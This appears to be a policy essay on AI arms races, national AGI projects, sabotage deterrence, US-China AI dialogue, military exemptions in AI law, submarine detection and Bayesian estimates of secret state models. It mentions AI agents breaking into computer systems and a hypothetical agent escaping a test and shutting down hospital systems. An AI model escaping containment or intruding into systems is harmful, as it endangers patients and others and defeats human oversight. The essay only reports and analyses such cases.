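The danger from information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins, because a tiny cut in safety can then turn certain defeat into certain victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, relaxes this assumption. In its model, a better position makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. More information can then make a race safer, depending on how decisive a small advantage is.

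A simplified example, which isn't the paper's own model, shows why. Two teams still have enmity of 1, but each team's chance of winning is 50% plus the difference between its score and its rival's. If neither team knows who is ahead, both choose safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If the teams learn that one leads by 0.3, the leader raises its safety to 0.6, because it is more likely to win and so to cause a disaster. The trailing team cuts its safety to 0.4. The leader's score is then 0.1 higher, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, slightly less than before. Learning that they were level would change nothing in this version with luck. In the original, where the highest score always wins, a lead of 0.3 would have produced safety of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, and learning that they were level would have made disaster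 certain.

Real AI development seems to involve a lot of luck, since nobody can be sure which training methods will work. That favours the later model. But a race in which the first AI to improve itself takes everything would be closer to the original model, at least near the end.

Both models leave out things that matter to governments. The teams choose once, can't change course when they learn more, and suffer equally from a disaster. Their information is also correct, but intelligence reports are often wrong, and a false report that a rival has almost caught up would be as dangerous as a true one.

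### A central national project

Some proposals for handling a race would work only if a government could tell how far its rival had got. One is a central national project, in which the US government would take direct control of AGI development, try to stay ahead and use its lead to set terms for everyone else. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat measuring the US lead as one of the plan's open problems. A project that was a year ahead could stop for several months to fix a safety fault, but the pause would seem too risky if its director wrongly thought the lead was two weeks.

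Barnett and Scher say such a project carries a high risk of war and of humans losing control of AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier development, so one would expect them to view a national race unfavorably. But a project that openly aims at dominance does give a rival a reason to attack it, and that objection doesn't depend on their other views.

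Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make centralised AGI development in the United States less dangerous if it happens, and takes no position on whether it should. Her design includes a division that tracks adversaries' progress and prepares plans for events such as the theft of a model's weights, a threat of military action or the discovery that a rival has built AGI. A board with legal powers could refuse to approve the next training run. The project would also keep the option of slowing down if its own researchers found that they couldn't make AGI safe. That option would be the hardest part of the design to preserve, because intelligence officers whose job is to watch for a Chinese breakthrough will keep finding possible signs of one.

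The race model gives a rough idea of how merging companies into a national project would change the chance of disaster. With five teams, enmity of 0.5, public information and a highest capability of 1, that chance is about 67%. If the teams merged into two and enmity stayed the same, it would fall to 42%. But companies in one country usually mind each other's success less than rival governments do. If the merger also raised enmity to 1, the chance of disaster would be 67% again.

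In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies to a purely national one. He thinks a joint project would be more legitimate and less adversarial, and its last phase would be agreements with adversaries. He also proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to assure governments that nobody is carrying out secret frontier training runs. Auditors could, for example, send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an undeclared run might answer late, which would alert the auditor without revealing what the chip was computing.

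Countries would join because membership would give them access to advanced chips. That incentive is weaker for China, which is already declining to buy some of the chips it can get. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if developers found ways to train with far less computing or across many scattered sites.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state that is about to gain overwhelming power through AI, first by spying and cyber attacks on its training runs and in the extreme case by strikes on its data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also suggest building data centres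 away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

For the threat to work, a state must first notice that its rival is making a dangerous advance, then decide that the advance crosses a line, warn the rival credibly and, if the warning fails, damage the project before it finishes. Barnett and Scher point out that the arrangement is stable only while countries can see each other's projects clearly and can reach them. They add that security at the laboratories has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but poor enough that foreign spies can still get in.

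A state can deter a nuclear attack without knowing exactly how many warheads its rival has, as long as its own would survive. But to deter an AI breakthrough, it has to know what is happening inside its rival's computers, which is what outside observers are worst at finding out. It may also have little time to do so, since a site as large as Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten days.

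A false alarm could be worse than no deterrence at all. If the United States destroyed a Chinese site that turned out to be running ordinary commercial services, China would have good reason to retaliate and to hide its next site underground. Sabotage also depends on rivals having reliable information about each other's progress. In the model, a close race can be most dangerous when rivals have that information and the threat of sabotage deters no one.

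Deterrence may still slow AI development even without perfect information. If companies and investors believed that the largest sites could become targets, they might spread their work across more sites or spend more on protection. Either would take time, though spreading the work out would also make it harder to monitor.

### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject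 "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. Beijing said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and continued to use the term AI.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Both men mainly handle economic affairs, so they can discuss commercial models fairly easily, but they are unlikely to know much about classified military programmes or to have permission to talk about them.

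On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks' purpose. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and open a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides set the next round for 27 November.

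The channel will need a lot of preparation before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

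Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and began shutting down systems at an American hospital. Without a warning, US officials might take it for a state attack. A call from Beijing within the hour could prevent a dangerous mistake if the Americans believed it. They would have some reason to doubt it, because a government that had deliberately launched the attack would make the same call.

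The channel would reveal very little about secret capabilities. A state with a hidden model would have a strong reason not to report an accident involving it, unless the damage was already spreading. Exchanging test methods shows how the other side measures its models, but not how well its best one scores. In the race model's terms, the talks therefore hardly change what each side knows about the other's capability, so the warning that information can make a race more dangerous barely applies to them. If the talks help, it is by reducing enmity or preventing accidents.

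The two countries kept competing while they talked. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new US chip rules in the same week that Trump and Xi promised in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

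The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced one apparent agreement about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always take part in military decisions, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and didn't mention limits on military systems. The understanding resembles the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024 about keeping people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it would cover a much wider range of operations.

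Neither government has explained what would count as human involvement. A government could claim to be keeping the promise whether an officer confirms every strike or a general approves a whole operation and leaves the software to choose each target. The other side would also find it very hard to check, because a missile hits its target the same way whether a person or a program chose it.

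## Putting unknown capabilities into a risk assessment

People who assess the risks of AI can't see the classified evidence, but they can work out which of their conclusions depend on it and how much.

### Where the public evidence runs out

Most forecasters extrapolate from tests of publicly available models. Suppose they expect a public model to be able to break into a well-defended network on its own by mid-2028. If some state is six months ahead, it will have that ability by the end of 2027, and defenders who planned around the forecast will be late. Companies' unreleased models cause the same error, probably far more often.

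The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. It found that recent gains came increasingly from further training after a model's initial training and from extra computing while it works on a question, and less from larger models alone. This makes secret adaptation more important. An agency could train a commercial model on classified examples and give it far more computing per question than most customers pay for. The adapted model might solve problems that the public version usually fails. The lead would probably be modest, because companies can use the same methods and sell the result.

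Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", where a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how it will perform in real use. The gap is wider for models adapted for military use, because outsiders can test only the commercial version, so even thorough published results are for a different system from the one an agency uses.

None of the review's eight sections on particular risks is specifically about military use, though states do appear in it, for example as backers of groups that use AI in cyberattacks. Leaving out such a section is defensible in a review of published science on general-purpose AI, but anyone who treats its list of risks as complete will miss much of what armed forces do with the technology.

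Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The version in force when Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 treated states as a possible danger, with one threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also let Anthropic give "trusted users" a model with weaker safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, offered as much assurance. An intelligence agency would be an obvious candidate, but Anthropic can't see what classified users ask Claude, so the monitoring would depend on the customer. The company has since rewritten the policy.

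Public records of AI accidents are incomplete for a similar reason. The AI Incident Database, the best-known collection, relies largely on press reports, so an accident on a classified network is included only if somebody tells a reporter. Some military accidents are too visible to hide. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which could identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died, and both governments later published findings. If an AI system wrongly put somebody on a watch list, the mistake would be easier to hide. A low count of recorded military incidents is therefore poor evidence that such incidents are rare.

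### Rules that leave defence out

The European Union's AI Act puts safety duties on organisations that supply or use AI, but exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exemption, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, therefore covers contractors as well as armies. It applies "with or without modification", so it includes ordinary commercial systems as well as adapted ones. Because the use must be "exclusively" for those purposes, if a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still applies to the hospitals' use.

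The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly by calling international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). International law restricts armed forces, for example by making them distinguish soldiers from civilians. Most states have also joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to check whether a new weapon is legal. But they don't have to publish the result, and no outside regulator receives technical documents or reports of serious incidents, which regulators do receive for high-risk civilian systems under the Act.

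A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier EU court rulings, and suggests that a future judgment could narrow the exemption. It also questions whether authorities can cleanly separate national security from public security, which the Act does cover. If the police and an intelligence agency share a face-recognition system to look for a terrorist, the Act might regulate the police's searches but not the agency's.

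Other rules have similar gaps. California's 2025 law on frontier models excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI covers only non-military uses. Diplomats discuss military AI in separate forums. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes the UN secretary-general's first report on the subject, published in 2025, and a General Assembly decision to hold informal exchanges in 2026. Such talks can produce shared principles, but they don't give anyone access to a system for testing.

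Armed forces also have their own rules, some of them strict. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions matter to a risk assessment mainly because they lead the defence sector to publish fewer test results and incident reports than civilian industry does, whether or not its systems are safer.

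### Accidents, misuse and surprise

Software that detects missile launches is an extreme example of how a secret system could fail. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there have been hardly any real ones. He describes a cycle in which people trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little. Secrecy could prolong the overconfident stage, since fewer independent people look for faults. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a computer warning of American missiles and correctly reported it as a malfunction. An officer whose superiors had told him that a new AI system was almost never wrong might have passed the warning on.

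Horowitz also gives reasons not to be alarmed. Armed forces want systems that work, they test them strictly, and leaders don't want to lose control over nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to expect care with launch decisions, but they are less reassuring about intelligence software, where a mistake harms the agency much less and users may never learn they made one.

Misuse can cause harm even when the system works perfectly. A secret surveillance programme used to need many analysts, any of whom might object or talk to a reporter. With a capable model, a handful of officials could search millions of messages for journalists' sources or political opponents. They could do this with a model that the public already has, so an assessor who asked only whether a state had a superior secret model would miss the risk.

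A superior model matters more for a sudden shift in power. In a March 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, distinguished two ways AI could give a state an advantage. Rivals would see a state filling the ocean with sensors and have time to respond, but they might not notice if it became much better at analysing data it already collected.

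Even so, a technical lead doesn't automatically give a state power over others. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and didn't attack the Soviet Union with them. Winter-Levy adds that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength and still can't make it give up what it cares about most.

### Submarines and the fear of losing a deterrent

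Governments can also cause a crisis by reacting to a capability that doesn't exist. The debate over AI and nuclear submarines shows how.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to strike back after a surprise attack. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are the safest way to preserve that ability, and they are Britain's only way. A rival that could find and destroy all of them might believe it could win a nuclear war.

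Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly find submarines by listening for them. This is hard because only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and modern submarines make very little noise. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI might help detect submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, such as sonar recordings, magnetic disturbances from a steel hull, and satellite images of slight wakes on the surface. An article from City St George's, a London university, suggested in 2025 that by the 2030s the oceans might become as transparent to sensors as the sky became to radar.

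In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He concluded that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, could improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also finds that, for now, physics keeps the seas "far from transparent".

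Sanchez can't examine a secret detector, but physics constrains secret programmes as well as public ones. A classified AI system still needs a signal to reach its sensors. Physics is therefore better evidence here than a budget or an official denial, neither of which limits what a hidden programme could do.

The strongest historical evidence on the other side is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines, which Winter-Levy says was quite good at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a large enough lead in AI could again put nuclear forces in danger. But its own list of requirements shows how difficult this would be, since an attacker would have to stop the victim from launching on warning and destroy every submarine at the same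 time.

Suppose eight missile submarines are at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the attacker finds all eight only 43% of the time (0.9^8). With a 99% chance for each, the attacker still misses at least one about 8% of the time, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads. The chances wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fooled the detection system once would probably fool it again. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation to find out whether it would work.

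Missiles on trucks may be easier to find, because satellites can see them and analysts already have many pictures to train software on. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) called it "far from clear" that AI would improve detection enough to threaten them. Defenders can respond cheaply with netting over roads, decoys and faster trucks.

Underwater drones complicate the assessment. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Horowitz (2026) said China could end up ahead in fielding new undersea systems, and that its drones could challenge the US Navy, especially in narrow areas such as the Taiwan Strait. Challenging the Navy there is a much smaller task than searching an ocean. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of Brookings on the physical limits to such drones' range, speed and communications, and reports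 that the US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years late. The Guardian describes much of the news about submarine detection as speculative and says most of it comes from China.

A speculative claim can still do harm if a government believes it. A state that thinks its deterrent is in danger might build more warheads, drive its missile trucks faster, or let junior commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. Winter-Levy points out that such measures could preserve deterrence but make an accidental launch more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that states less confident in their ability to strike back are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating early warning to save a few minutes. A false rumour about AI could therefore lead a government to use a badly tested AI system.

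In 1981, the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, began a worldwide watch for signs of an American surprise attack. Its officers in London had to report details like how many lights were on at the Ministry of Defence at night. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, said that many of his colleagues didn't believe in the danger but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. The United States was not planning an attack. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the Soviet alarm became during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

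AI could make misunderstandings of this kind harder to correct. *Waltzing into uncertainty* uses the example of Russia to argue that nuclear states understand deterrence differently, so the same AI system could look defensive to its owner and threatening to a rival. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of many "unknown unknowns" in how AI will affect nuclear decisions. States often promise to keep a "human in the loop", but the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they haven't agreed on what that means.

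The risk that a government acts out of fear depends on what its leaders believe about a rival's capabilities, whether or not they are right. Good evidence that a detector doesn't exist reduces that risk only if the government that fears the detector trusts the evidence.

### An illustrative estimate

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how an assessor could include an unknown model in an overall risk estimate. Suppose the assessor wants to estimate the chance of a defined AI catastrophe within ten years and suspects that a particular state has a separate government model.

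1. Before looking at the evidence, she gives such a model a 5% chance of existing. This starting figure is called a prior. Earlier secret programmes are a reason not to set it at zero, but they can't show whether 1% or 20% would be better.
2. She then observes that the state openly relies on commercial models. She thinks this would happen with probability 0.9 if it had no secret model, and 0.3 if it had one.
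3. The chance that the model exists and she sees this evidence is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. The chance that it doesn't exist and she sees the evidence is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The updated chance of a secret model is 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.855), or about 1.7%.
4. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% without a secret model and 10% with one. The total is 0.017 × 10% + 0.983 × 1%, or about 1.16%.

A colleague who started at 20% and used the same evidence would end with a 7.7% chance that a secret model exists and a total risk of about 1.7%. The two estimates of whether the model exists would still differ by a factor of more than four, because the evidence is too weak to overcome the different starting points. The two estimates of total risk would be closer, since most of that risk comes from dangers that don't require a secret model.

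| Assumption changed | Prior | Updated chance of a secret model | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.7% | 1.16% |
| None | 20% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Reliance on commercial models is equally likely either way | 5% | 5% | 1.45% |
| Reliance on commercial models is equally likely either way | 20% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Risk is 50% if a secret model exists | 5% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Risk is 50% if a secret model exists | 20% | 7.7% | 4.8% |

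The 0.3 is probably the easiest input to challenge. If the secret model had only a few hundred users, the evidence would be almost as likely if the model existed as if it didn't, so the assessor would have learned very little. The 10% is just as doubtful, because nobody has observed what a state does with such a model.

The 1% must also cover accidents and misuse involving commercial and adapted models, and crises caused by false fears. A lower chance of a separate government model is no reason to lower the estimates of those risks.

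### Errors in weighing the evidence

By the same arithmetic, silence is weak evidence. Suppose the chance of hearing nothing about a secret model this year is 95% if it exists and 100% if it doesn't. A year of silence would lower the assessor's estimated probability that the model exists from 5% to only about 4.8%. Someone who took the silence as proof that there was no model, or as proof of good security, would be overconfident.

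Suspicion becomes unfalsifiable when every possible observation is taken to support it, as happened with US analysts and Iraq in 2002. The Pentagon's purchases of commercial models and an end to those purchases can't both be evidence that it has a better secret model. If open reliance on commercial models lowers the chance of a secret model from 5% to 1.7%, the absence of that reliance has to raise it, in this example to about 27%. Analysts can guard against unfalsifiable suspicion by writing down, before the next disclosure, what it would have to contain to weaken the suspicion.

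Counting one leak several times can turn weak evidence into near-certainty. Suppose a leak is three times as likely when a secret model exists as when none does. One such leak would raise an estimated probability of 5% to about 14%. If five news outlets repeat the story and the assessor treats each as a separate source, her estimate rises to about 93%. The reports about Claude in the Caracas raid could easily mislead someone this way, because most of them go back to one article.

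Reassuring evidence has the same problem. Pentagon staff complain about their official AI tools, and the department has been slow to switch to new suppliers, but both may be true simply because ordinary offices don't have a better model. Treating them as two independent observations, each as strong as the evidence in the example, would cut the chance from 5% to 0.6%, while the evidence supports a figure closer to 1.7%.

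### Deciding when nobody agrees on the probabilities

Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on a full list of what might happen. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general: governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. Waiting is less useful for secret capabilities, because the evidence may never arrive.

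Scenarios let planners prepare for several possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development developed four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, presented by Bengio and colleagues, that range from stagnation to acceleration. A defence ministry could write similar scenarios for what a rival might be hiding. The rival might use ordinary commercial models, have an adapted model that is unusually good at cyberattacks, have a separate model more advanced than anyone else's, or have nothing special while the ministry's own leaders are convinced that it does. The ministry could then look for policies that work tolerably well in all four cases. However, readers often treat scenarios as equally likely or remember only the most dramatic one, and planners can't include a surprise they haven't imagined.

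Using ranges keeps the arithmetic while showing that the inputs are guesses. With priors from 1% to 20%, the total risk in the example runs from 1.03% to 1.7%, which is narrow enough to be useful. If the strength of the evidence also varies from 0.3 to 0.9, and the risk with a secret model from 2% to 50%, the total could be anything from 1.0% to 10.8%. This wider range better reflects the uncertainty, but an official could use it to defend almost any policy. The ends of the range are also guesses, although they may look like firm limits.

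Worst-case planning makes sense when protection is cheap and the loss would be permanent. A government should probably fix flaws in its nuclear communications even if it thinks a secret AI that could exploit them is unlikely to exist. It works badly for expensive or threatening measures, because a planner can always imagine something worse, and a rival may interpret the preparations as an attack. During the missile gap, the United States planned this way and built hundreds of missiles to counter a very small Soviet force.

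An assessor can also estimate how much it is worth spending to find out more before acting. Suppose the catastrophe in the example would cost $1 trillion, and a protective measure costing $20 billion would halve its probability. If there is no secret model, the measure prevents an expected $5 billion of damage, so it isn't worth buying. If there is one, it prevents an expected $50 billion, a net gain of $30 billion. A perfect investigation would be worth 7.7% of that gain, or $2.3 billion, to the person who started at 20%, but only about $0.5 billion to the person who started at 5%, so they would disagree about whether to spend $1 billion on it. The method's main weakness is that it relies on probabilities people already disagree about. Real investigations are also imperfect, and a rival can plant false clues.

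Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, recommends starting with "no-regrets moves", which are worth making whatever the truth is. She suggests including AI experts in nuclear policy, searching nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, keeping channels open between rivals, and being careful with public talk of a race to build a wonder weapon. Governments can do most of this without deciding how likely it is that a secret model exists. But her list leaves out expensive measures that would be worthwhile only if a dangerous secret model existed, such as replacing a vulnerable part of the nuclear force. Governments still have to judge how likely such a model is before deciding on those measures.
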